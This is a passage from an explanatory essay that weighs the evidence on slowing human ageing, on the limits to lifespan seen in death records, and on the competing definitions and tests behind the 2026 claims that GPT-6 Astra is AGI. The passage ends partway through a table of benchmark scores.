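
The studies differed most in their control groups. Wisconsin's control monkeys could eat almost as much as they liked, and their food was about 28% sugar. The National Institute on Aging gave its controls fixed portions to prevent obesity, with food that was about 4% sugar. These controls weighed less than Wisconsin's and may in effect have been on a mild version of the diet being tested. The monkeys also started the diet at different ages in the two studies. The National Institute on Aging started some while they were still growing, which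 seems to have brought no benefit.

On this reading, eating less helps a monkey that would otherwise overeat, but restricting food further adds little. That would be useful for public health but disappointing for radical life extension. The studies took about 25 years to produce results from fewer than 200 animals.

### Turning cells partly back

Rapamycin and calorie restriction are meant to slow ageing, while partial reprogramming is meant to reverse it in old cells. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi found that switching on four genes, *Oct4*, *Sox2*, *Klf4* and *c-Myc*, could turn a mouse's skin cells into something like the cells of an early embryo. Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for this work in 2012. The proteins these genes make control which other genes are active, and over a few weeks they remove most of the epigenetic marks a cell has built up, which are chemical tags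 that affect which genes the cell uses without changing its DNA sequence.

Some of the marks change with age, but others determine a cell's identity, such as whether it is a skin cell. A body whose cells lost their identity would soon die. In 2013 researchers in Madrid switched on all four genes throughout living mice, and the animals developed teratomas, tumours that contain a mix of tissues. Researchers therefore try to stop the process after the age-related marks have begun to change but before the cells lose their identity.

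In 2016 a team at the Salk Institute in California tried this in mice with a disease resembling rapid ageing. The team switched on the four genes for two days in every seven, and the mice lived about 30% longer. But a treatment that helps animals with a life-shortening disease may do nothing for healthy ones.

The most direct evidence about cells came from David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard in 2020. The team left out *c-Myc*, which can cause cancer, and used a virus to carry the other three genes into the eyes of mice. *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reports that damaged optic nerves regrew, and that sight improved in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. When the researchers blocked enzymes that help to remove methyl groups, a common kind of epigenetic mark, the benefit disappeared. This supports Sinclair's view that the treatment worked by resetting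 the marks. However, the three genes also helped injured nerves to regrow in young mice, so regrowth alone doesn't prove that a cell has become younger.

The company Rejuvenate Bio tested the same three genes in healthy mice aged 124 weeks, roughly equivalent to people in their late seventies. It reported in 2023 that treatment more than doubled their median remaining life, from about 9 weeks to about 18.5. The doubling sounds far more impressive than it is, because total lifespan rose by only about 7%, from 133 weeks to 142.5. The experiment was also small, but the result is still encouraging for a treatment that started so late.

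### Three patients, one eye each

Sinclair co-founded Life Biosciences, a Boston company that has turned the three-gene method into a treatment called ER-100. On 28 January 2026 Life Biosciences (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a human trial of ER-100, the first for any treatment of this kind. On 9 June the company announced that the first participant had received ER-100.

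A doctor injects the virus into one eye. The genes it carries stay off until the participant takes doxycycline, a common antibiotic. Participants take it every day for eight weeks, but can stop if something goes wrong. They also take a steroid to limit inflammation caused by the virus.

*Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*, a trial registration reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists safety as the main purpose. The company plans to enrol up to 18 people aged 40 to 85, 12 with glaucoma and 6 who have recently lost sight because too little blood reached the optic nerve. After the first person receives each new dose, 28 days pass before two others receive it. There is no untreated group, and everyone knows who has had the treatment. Follow-up lasts five years, and the registration lists April 2027 as the date for the main results and February 2032 for the end of the study.

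*Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reports that the first results came at an eye doctors' conference in October. Life Biosciences' *First-ever Clinical Study of Epigenetic Restoration* describes three people with glaucoma 56 days after the injection, none of whom had a serious side effect. The company attributed the milder side effects to the injection, the steroid or earlier conditions, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose.

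Three people are too few to show that the treatment is safe. Even if serious side effects affected 60% of patients, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none among three. Eight weeks is also too short to reveal most cancers, and cancer is the main worry about reprogramming. The longevity researcher Matt Kaeberlein told Ledford that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", but he thought the eye was a sensible place to start because side effects there are less likely to kill.

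Two of the three participants also did better on a visual field test, in which a person presses a button on seeing faint lights at different points. Both improved by more than 4 decibels at 28% or more of the points, which would be at least about 15 points on a common 54-point version of the test. A 4-decibel improvement means the person can detect a light about 2.5 times fainter than before.

This could be a real improvement, but scores also vary with attention and practice, and most of all where the eye is badly damaged. If the difference between two tests of a damaged point had a standard deviation of 5 decibels, chance alone would raise about a fifth of such points by more than 4 decibels. Life Biosciences did not report how many points got worse or the average change across the whole field, either of which would help distinguish a benefit from noise.

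Even complete success in this trial could not show that ER-100 extends life, because it treats one disease in one eye, and glaucoma is rarely fatal. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, chief scientific officer of Life Biosciences, told Ledford that the company was not looking at whole-body rejuvenation for now. That would require delivering the genes to many organs at the right dose, and a single cell reprogrammed too far in any of them could start a tumour.

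### Waiting for deaths

The most convincing test of a treatment for ageing is to give it to some people and a placebo to others, and compare the number of deaths. How long this takes depends on the size of the effect and the age of the volunteers.

A drug that cut the risk of death at every age by 20% would add roughly 2.6 years of life, because an adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years (8 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 2.6). A trial would need about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Ten thousand 70-year-olds, of whom about 2% would normally die in the first year, would provide that many in about three years. With ten thousand 45-year-olds, whose yearly risk is about 0.3%, the trial would take about 13 years. To find out whether the drug raised maximum lifespan, researchers would have to wait until nearly all the volunteers had died.

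A drug with a radical effect would be much easier to test. To add 30 years in the same way, it would have to cut the risk of death at each age by about 93%. Among 500 people aged 70 on a placebo, about ten would die in the first year, compared with probably one or none among 500 on the drug. If the drug worked at once, a trial would show the effect within a few years. The slowness of trials therefore mainly makes it hard to prove modest gains, or gains from treatments that must begin early in life. It does less to explain the lack of evidence for large gains late in life.

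No large trial has tested whether rapamycin lengthens human life. *Nutrient-Response Pathways in Healthspan and Lifespan Regulation* describes a small trial in which 25 people aged 70 to 95 took the drug or a placebo for eight weeks. It could show only whether older people tolerated the drug. *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, reports that low doses of rapamycin or a related drug improved some responses to vaccines in other small studies, but that long-term use still raises concerns about metabolism and weakened immunity. Some people already take rapamycin in the hope of living longer, but without a comparison group their experience will reveal little about whether it works.

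### Clocks that stand in for deaths

To get answers sooner, many researchers use ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from marks on DNA or substances in the blood. To build a simple one, they measure many such markers in people of known age and fit a formula:

estimated age = *b*₀ + *b*₁*m*₁ + *b*₂*m*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*m*ₙ

Each *m* is the level of one marker, and each *b* is a weight chosen to bring the estimates as close as possible to the real ages. If the formula gives 65 for a 60-year-old, researchers take this as a sign of faster ageing. Some newer clocks use weights chosen to predict death or disease instead of age.

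An ageing clock relies only on correlations, so a treatment can change a marker without changing whatever makes people age. For example, dyeing someone's hair would lower the reading of a clock based on grey hair. Serious clocks use better markers, but the only way to be sure that lowering a clock's reading lengthens life is to lower it in many people and see whether they live longer. That takes as long as the trials that clocks are supposed to replace, though a clock that passed such a test could speed up later trials.

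A 2026 study of the drug rentosertib shows another difficulty. Insilico Medicine used AI to help develop the drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and becomes more common with age. The drug blocks TNIK, a protein the company chose partly because it is linked to several processes involved in ageing. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes how researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 trial participants and applied six ageing clocks built by different groups. All six pointed towards a younger biological age.

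The drug may have slowed ageing, but it may simply have treated the lung disease. Scarred lungs and the inflammation around them change the proteins in the blood, and some of these changes resemble those of old age. As patients improved, their blood would look younger even if they were ageing as fast as before. Garth notes that the researchers acknowledged this ambiguity.

The agreement among the six clocks does not settle the question, because they all used the same blood samples. If the disease changed the proteins in ways that resemble ageing, it could skew all six results. A trial in older people with healthy lungs would be more informative. Researchers could also test whether other drugs for the same disease, not chosen for any effect on ageing, lower the clocks' age estimates as much. If they do, the clocks are probably responding to the disease.

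### Repairing the damage

In the early 2000s Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who trained as a computer scientist, proposed a more ambitious approach called Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). He argued that medicine could periodically remove the damage left by the processes that cause ageing, much as a mechanic keeps a vintage car going. He thought this wouldn't require understanding or slowing the processes themselves.

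SENS divides the damage into seven kinds and proposes a repair for each:

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells | Replace them with stem cells |
| Cells that divide too much, as in cancer | Remove their means of dividing indefinitely |
| Worn-out cells that refuse to die | Kill them with drugs or the immune system |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put backup copies of the genes in the cell nucleus |
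| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes that break it down |
| Waste between cells | Clear it with antibodies or vaccines |
| Stiff links between proteins outside cells | Break them with drugs |

Sinclair, unlike de Grey, treats much of ageing as lost epigenetic information that a cell can recover. If Sinclair is right, a few genes might undo a good deal of ageing at once. In de Grey's view, reprogramming would leave several kinds of damage in place, such as the stiff links between proteins, so doctors would need many treatments.

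Repairing a single kind of ageing damage has had mixed results in mice. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic destroyed many worn-out cells in genetically altered mice from middle age onwards, and median lifespan rose by about a quarter. But fisetin, a plant compound supposed to kill such cells, did not extend the lives of ordinary mice when the Interventions Testing Program tested it.

De Grey can reply that repairing only one kind of damage should not be expected to do much. Suppose each of seven kinds of damage causes one seventh of the deaths at every age, and a mouse's risk of death doubles every four months. Completely repairing one kind would then add 4 × log₂(7/6) months of life, which is less than a month. Repairing three kinds would add about three months, and repairing six would add about eleven. Only repairing all seven would stop the rise in deaths. Real kinds of damage are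 not equal or independent, as the Mayo Clinic's much larger gain suggests, but the model shows why SENS needs a test of combined treatments.

A good test would use ordinary, healthy, middle-aged mice, because a treatment that works only from birth would not help adults. It would compare each repair alone, all of them together, and every combination that leaves one out. With seven repairs and an untreated group, that makes 16 groups, or 1,600 mice at 100 per group. The groups with one repair missing matter most, because they show which repairs contribute and which are useless or harmful.

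The LEV Foundation, which de Grey set up in 2022 and named after longevity escape velocity, began a smaller experiment of this kind in 2023. It tested four treatments on about 1,000 mice aged 18 months: a gene therapy to rebuild the ends of chromosomes, transplants of blood stem cells, a drug to kill worn-out cells, and rapamycin. The foundation aimed to add at least a year to both average and maximum lifespan, but the gains were smaller than that.

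This result counts against the hope that a handful of existing treatments would be enough, but it hardly tests SENS as a whole. Rapamycin slows growth signals and is not a repair in de Grey's sense, and the experiment left several of the seven kinds of damage untouched. Supporters could make the same defence after almost any failure until someone has all seven repairs working in mice. They could make the idea testable sooner by predicting how many months a given set of repairs should add to lifespan.

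## What death records say about longer human lives

No trial has shown that a treatment slows human ageing, so the main direct evidence about how long people can live comes from death records. These records show how quickly ordinary medicine has postponed death, and how much faster it would have to do so for anyone to live for centuries. Demographers disagree over whether the records also show a limit to human lifespan.

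### The Gompertz law

In 1825 Benjamin Gompertz, an actuary in London, observed that an adult's risk of death rises by roughly the same percentage with each year of age. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, gives the modern form of this Gompertz law:

*μ*(*x*) = *α*e^(*βx*)

Here *μ*(*x*) is the death rate at age *x*, which for most ages is close to the chance of dying within a year. The constant *α* sets the overall level of risk and *β* sets how steeply it rises with age, so the risk doubles every (ln 2)/*β* years. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to American men in 2010–2019 and estimates *β* at about 0.085, so their risk doubled about every eight years of age. On that fit, their yearly risk of death was about 0.17% at 40 and 5% at 80.

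If a treatment halved the risk of death at every age, everyone would face the risk of a person eight years younger and would live only about eight years longer. Each further halving would add another eight years, so a 90% cut would add only about 27 years. Curing a disease that caused a quarter of all deaths at every age would add about 3.3 years. Adding a century this way would require cutting the risk to about 1/5,800 of its present level.

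Slowing the rise in the risk of death with age would extend lives much more. According to the figures for American men, half of those alive at 40 die by about 82. If their risk doubled every 16 years after 40 instead of every eight, half would reach 108. This is why many researchers would rather treat ageing than cure its diseases one by one.

Ordinary medicine seems to have lowered the risk of death without slowing its rise with age. Kirkwood describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Death rates differed greatly, but in all of them the rate doubled with about every eight years of age after 40. Australians in Japanese prison camps in 1945 died at a far higher rate than civilians in Australia, but their risk rose just as steeply with age. The rate of increase may not be completely fixed, since one study of historical populations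 found that generations with fewer early deaths tended to have a steeper rise in death rates later in life.

In experiments on fruit flies, temperature changed how steeply the risk of death rose with age, while diet changed only the level of risk. Flies that switched diets soon had the same risk as flies that had always eaten the new diet.

### Longevity escape velocity

If a person's risk doubles every eight years, it rises by about 9% a year. Medicine could cancel that rise by lowering the death rate at every age by about 8.3% a year. In symbols, if death rates at each age fall continuously at a rate *r*, a person whose risk is now *μ*₀ will have this risk after *t* years:

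*μ*₀e^((*β* − *r*)*t*)

The risk stays constant if *r* equals *β* and falls if *r* is larger. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) named this threshold "actuarial escape velocity" and put it at about 10% a year. He compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing if it is weak but carries the jumper upwards if it is strong enough.

The following table applies the formula to people aged 50 who have a yearly risk of 0.4%:

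| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | What happens to each person's risk | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubles every 8 years | 82 |
| 2% | Doubles every 10 years | 88 |
| 4% | Doubles every 15 years | 98 |
| 6% | Doubles every 28 years | 117 |
| 8.3% | Stays the same | 223 |
| 10% | Halves every 37 years | Never |

In the last row, about 81% of the group would never die, which is absurd. The formula leaves out accidents and other deaths that do not depend on age, so actuaries often add a constant to it. With even a small constant, everyone eventually dies.

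Death rates have fallen far more slowly than 8.3% a year. In rich countries the yearly death rate of 85-year-old women was about 0.2 in the first half of the twentieth century and about 0.1 by the century's end. If most of that fall took place over 50 years, it averaged about 1.4% a year. At 95 the rate fell from about 0.4 to 0.3, or roughly 0.6% a year on the same assumption. Escape velocity would require death rates to halve every eight years, which would leave them at about a thousandth of today's level after 80 years.

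De Grey argued that this could come from successive treatments, none of which would need to add centuries on its own. A first generation of treatments that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give people about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop a second generation, and so on. People who were already frail when the first treatments arrived might gain only 20 or 30 years, while those slightly younger would never become frail. He therefore suggested that, if death rates kept falling by 10% a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The table shows how such a small difference could matter so much, because the median age at death rises by more than a century between the 6% and 8.3% rows.

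The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that researchers can keep up the pace. Nobody has lived to 130, so a treatment that works on 80-year-olds would not reveal what kills people at that age. De Grey assumed that scientists would foresee and repair each new problem in time. Scientists might study a problem first in short-lived animals, but they would still have to test the repair in people.

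The argument remains popular. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, asks whether people now in middle age will just miss the treatments that save their children. The title is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. With no further medical progress, the 50-year-olds in the table have about a 56% chance of living to 80. If the first effective treatments took 30 years, nearly half of them would already be dead, and the rest would need treatments that worked in old bodies.

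### The steady rise of record life expectancy

In 1990 public health and ageing researcher Jay Olshansky and his colleagues argued that life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85. Life expectancy for Japanese women reached 85 in 2002, according to N-IUSSP's *Progression de l'espérance de vie*.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, argued that experts had repeatedly been wrong when they announced a ceiling on life expectancy. They found that the highest female life expectancy in any country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, or about 40 years in all. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), which updates their graph, shows Norway in the lead in the mid-1800s, the non-Maori population of New Zealand by 1880, and Japan later. Oeppen and Vaupel attributed apparent plateaus in single countries to leaders falling behind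 and laggards catching up.

Under the eight-year rule, death rates at every age must fall by about 2.1% a year for life expectancy to rise by three months a year. Even this celebrated trend was only a quarter of escape velocity. Oeppen did not think it could last for ever, but told the Los Angeles Times that "we're nowhere near" the limit.

A straight line can also hide changes in what is causing the rise. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* re-examines the data and finds that life expectancy rose faster while doctors were defeating infectious diseases than later, when most gains came from treating heart disease. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds perhaps nine. Once nearly all children survive, medicine has to prevent many more deaths to raise the average by the same amount.

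### Whether the oldest people have reached a ceiling

Life expectancy is an average, so it could keep rising even if nobody could live past a certain age. Dong, Milholland and Vijg (2016), in *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan*, looked for such an age in two ways. One was to track the age with the fastest gains in survival, which they reasoned should keep rising if there were no limit. Scientific American reported that this age rose for most of the twentieth century but levelled off at about 99 around 1980.

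They then examined people who had died at 110 or older in the United States, France, Japan and Britain between 1968 and 2006. The highest age at death each year rose quickly from the 1970s to the early 1990s and stopped rising around 1995, according to Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *Maximum human lifespan has already been reached, Einstein researchers conclude*. Jeanne Calment of France, who holds the record, died in 1997 at 122. The team put the natural limit at about 115, with occasional exceptions, and the chance of anyone surviving past 125 at less than 1 in 10,000. *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* (Kwon, 2017) reports that five research groups published formal rebuttals. Vijg later said in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* that critics never found flaws in the data.

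Even if the data are sound, they may not show a limit to human lifespan. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* cites estimates that people over 110 have about a 50% chance of dying each year. If so, only about one in 4,000 people who reach 110 will reach 122, and doubling the number who reach 110 raises the expected record by one year. After a life as exceptionally long as Calment's, the record could easily stand for decades even if there were no fixed limit.

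Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The plateau of human mortality*, studied how the risk of death changed with age among 3,836 Italians who were 105 or older between 2009 and 2015. Italy's statistics office had checked their ages against official certificates. Between 65 and 80, the risk for women born in 1904 had risen by about 10% with each year of age. After 105, the estimated rise was 1.3% a year, with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the data were consistent with no rise. The yearly chance of dying was about 47.5%. Barbi and colleagues concluded that if human lifespan has a limit, people have not yet reached it.

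The average risk of death can stay flat while individuals continue to age. For example, a group of 500 robust people with a 30% yearly risk of death and 500 frail people with a 70% risk has an average risk of 50%. After a year, 350 robust and 150 frail people remain. If each survivor's risk then rises by a fifth, to 36% for the robust and 84% for the frail, the average is still only 50.4%, because so many of the frail have died. Kirkwood said in KQED's *The Age Plateau* that demographic studies of this kind cannot identify the biological reasons for a plateau.

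Another objection is that errors in the data could explain the plateau. If a few people are younger than their documents state, they lower the apparent risk of death at extreme ages. Saul Newman argued that rare random errors could produce Barbi's plateau. Wachter, one of Barbi's co-authors, replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) that this would require implausibly many errors, and that the way Italy registered births ruled out the supposed clerical mistakes for people over 110.

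The plateau may not be universal. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* notes that death rates in Italy have, unusually, fallen even after age 105, and that such a fall can make the risk of death seem to level off with age. The Gompertz law fits old-age deaths poorly in France and Italy but reasonably well in Sweden and the Netherlands. But Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, found a constant risk of death after 108 in both French and Italian data, and judged any fixed limit on lifespan below 130 years implausible.

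Even if Barbi and colleagues are right about the plateau, very long lives are unlikely without new medicine. If the yearly risk of death stays at 47.5%, a person of 105 can expect to live about another year and a half, and has roughly a one in ten million chance of reaching 130.

### The slowdown since 1990

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. They defined radical life extension as life expectancy rising by 0.3 years per calendar year, which is roughly the pace of the twentieth century and less than a third of escape velocity. At that rate, a population with a life expectancy of 85 in 2019 would reach only about 109 by 2100.

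Most of these populations fell short even of this. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, where the largest improvements had come recently. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that, on average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these places can expect to reach 100 at current death rates. Hong Kong had the highest shares, at 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys. Olshansky and colleagues estimate that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

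They also calculated that each further gain becomes harder. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% cut in death rates, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut. The eight-year rule gives 8.3% for both, close to the men's figure but far below the women's, so the women's figure deserves some caution. TIME's *Don't Expect to Live Significantly Longer, at Least Not in This Century* reports that about 70% of women would have to reach 100 for a life expectancy of 110. By the eight-year rule, raising life expectancy from 88 to 110 would require cutting death rates by about 85% at every age.

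These life expectancies describe imaginary people who face a single year's death rates throughout their lives. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six forecasting methods to estimate how long real generations will live. They studied people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years with each successive birth year from 1900 to 1938. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For the generations studied, the forecast rise is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37–52% slower, and none of them is forecast to average 100.

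Andrade and colleagues tested the methods by forecasting the lifespans of people born between 1919 and 1938 and comparing the forecasts with actual records. Some forecasts were too low, but errors of that size would explain 13–79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. In a separate test for Switzerland, doubling the future fall in death rates still left gains below their earlier pace.

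Most of the slowdown comes from smaller gains in child survival. In Switzerland, better survival before the age of five added 0.24 years per birth year in the earlier period but only 0.07 in the later one. Gains after 60 slowed only slightly, from 0.11 to a forecast 0.09. This pattern is expected once few young children die, so it is weak evidence that old people are approaching a biological limit. Andrade and colleagues state that their results neither support nor refute such a limit.

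Regional data also suggest that the slowdown is partly avoidable. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) tracked life expectancy in 450 regions of western Europe from 1992 to 2019. In the tenth of regions with the lowest life expectancy, men gained 129 days a year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the tenth with the highest, the annual gain fell only from 90 days to 77. Much of the difference is explained by rising death rates between the ages of 55 and 74 in large areas, particularly in Germany and France, and people of that age are far below any plausible limit on lifespan.

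Bonnet and colleagues call progress in the leading regions remarkably stable, but women's gains there fell from 60 days a year to 44. Escape velocity would require gains of at least 365 days a year. *A demographic perspective on longevity and healthspan* (Vignoli, Strozza and colleagues, 2026) repeats the conclusion that leading regions are still extending life, relying on the same study. It adds that total life expectancy at 60 has risen twice as fast as healthy life expectancy, so many of the extra years are spent in illness.

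### Treatments that no record covers

All these studies describe people who never received a treatment that slows ageing. The Harvard biologist William Mair accepts in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that medicine did not slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, but notes that no health programme in those years was trying to. Records of how long people lived with existing medicine therefore cannot show what a new kind of medicine would do.

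Olshansky and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed", and they call the limits they found "not brick walls". De Grey accepted their data but complained that they declared breakthroughs implausible in the title without giving a reason. The biologist Steven Austad, who has a long-standing bet with Olshansky about extreme lifespans, called the work compelling as an account of the recent past. The two sides therefore disagree less about death records than about whether researchers will find a way to slow ageing.

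Treated people might still face a limit on lifespan. In July 2026 researchers published a model in which random DNA mutations build up in cells. *Ultimate Limit of The Human Lifespan May Be Identified, Study Suggests* (Starr, 2026) reports that long-lived brain cells are among the most vulnerable. *Scientists May Have Found the Ultimate Limit of the Human Lifespan* (Fike, 2026) reports that these mutations could limit lifespan even if doctors reversed every part of ageing that can be reversed. But the model does not show that mutations will always be beyond repair, so it is strongest as evidence against treatments that would leave the mutations in place.

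Old death records cannot cover new treatments, so the slowdown they show does not rule out radical life extension. But that does not make it more likely, and support has to come from experiments. De Grey proposed a demanding one, in which researchers would begin treating healthy mice from a long-lived strain at two thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. Mouse experiments so far have fallen well short of that.

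If such treatments reached most people, the effect would soon show in death records. Death rates that fell by 8.3% a year would be about 35% lower after five years, compared with about 10% lower at the past pace of 2% a year. In a country that records hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, that difference would be easy to detect long before anyone reached 150.

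## Tests of AI systems against definitions of general intelligence

AGI is the only one of the three goals that prominent people say has already been achieved. No one has lived to 150, and no molecular assembler has built another. Anyone can try the leading AI systems, which now do some things better than nearly everyone. But no accepted test settles whether a system has general intelligence. The same system can be far better than people at one task and worse than a child at another, so two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

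Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that the term "artificial general intelligence" was loose from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, but almost nobody noticed. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase as a book title. His colleagues wanted a name for machines with broad abilities, because people were by then calling chess programs and spam filters "artificial intelligence". The name described a goal, but they set no standard for judging whether a machine had reached it.

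### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman, the company's president, counted it as AGI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told journalists that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

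Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang had already made one such declaration that year, according to TechSpot (2026). *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen said in June that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier. All three men profit from enthusiasm about AI, which is a good reason to check the claim, though it could still be true.

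The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his objection that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and welcomed signs that it builds symbolic models of unfamiliar situations, which he had long argued AI would need. He thought the main unknown was how robust that ability is.

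Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle whether a system has achieved it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

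### What each definition counts as success

Several groups have tried to define general intelligence. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests reasoning in AI systems, uses a definition based on learning. Another standard comes from a bet that Marcus made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI.

| Definition | What counts as success | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
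| Google DeepMind's levels | Matching a given share of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks | Chatbots had reached the lowest level by 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI gave no score for Astra on its own test of such work |
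| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Near-perfect scores on one family of games |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Doing at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | In September Marcus knew of no system that had done any |

Legg and other DeepMind researchers published their levels in 2023. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and higher levels require beating 90%, 99% and finally all skilled adults. The scheme leaves out physical tasks. It treats AGI as a matter of degree, so Brockman could be right about a low level and Walsh about a high one. Forrester takes roughly this view and accepts AGI at a barely competent level.

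In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and co-authors including Marcus published a definition based on a well-tested model of human cognition (Fortune, 2026). It scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because the points are added, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system that could not form new long-term memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, although a person in that condition could hardly keep a job. If the ten scores were multiplied instead, the same system would score zero.

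OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether "most" means most tasks, most jobs or most wages, or whether it includes physical work. Johnson objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asks why economic value should define intelligence at all. OpenAI has a relevant test, GDPval, in which experts compare AI work with that of professionals from 44 occupations, but the company gave no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. Even a high score would reflect performance on separate assignments rather than whole jobs.

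Economic statistics cannot settle whether AGI has arrived, because they reflect AI's effects, which can lag far behind its abilities. Investors who expected AGI to bring rapid growth would probably save less and borrow more, pushing up interest rates, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that rates do not reflect its arrival. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but Acemoglu made that estimate before Astra existed.

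The ten tasks in the bet include following the plot of a new film, writing a legal brief without inventing cases and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that did the seven easier tasks would still need one of these three to reach the required eight. Forrester complains that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which seems fair, since almost no person could do eight of them. A system's failure to do eight would therefore be weak evidence that it falls short of people in general.

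### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared the evidence on Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over more than 70 years. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

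The Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the oldest test on the list, Turing's imitation game. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at once, and they took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Few researchers concluded that GPT-4.5 was AGI, so passing Turing's test no longer persuades many people that a machine is AGI. The Society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

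Other tests involve living and working in the world. The coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot student test requires a robot to take university courses and earn a degree. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a system to do the jobs that people do for pay. These tests are closer than a written exam to what most people mean by general ability, but they are slow and expensive to run.

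The scores that the Society lists for Astra are uneven:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
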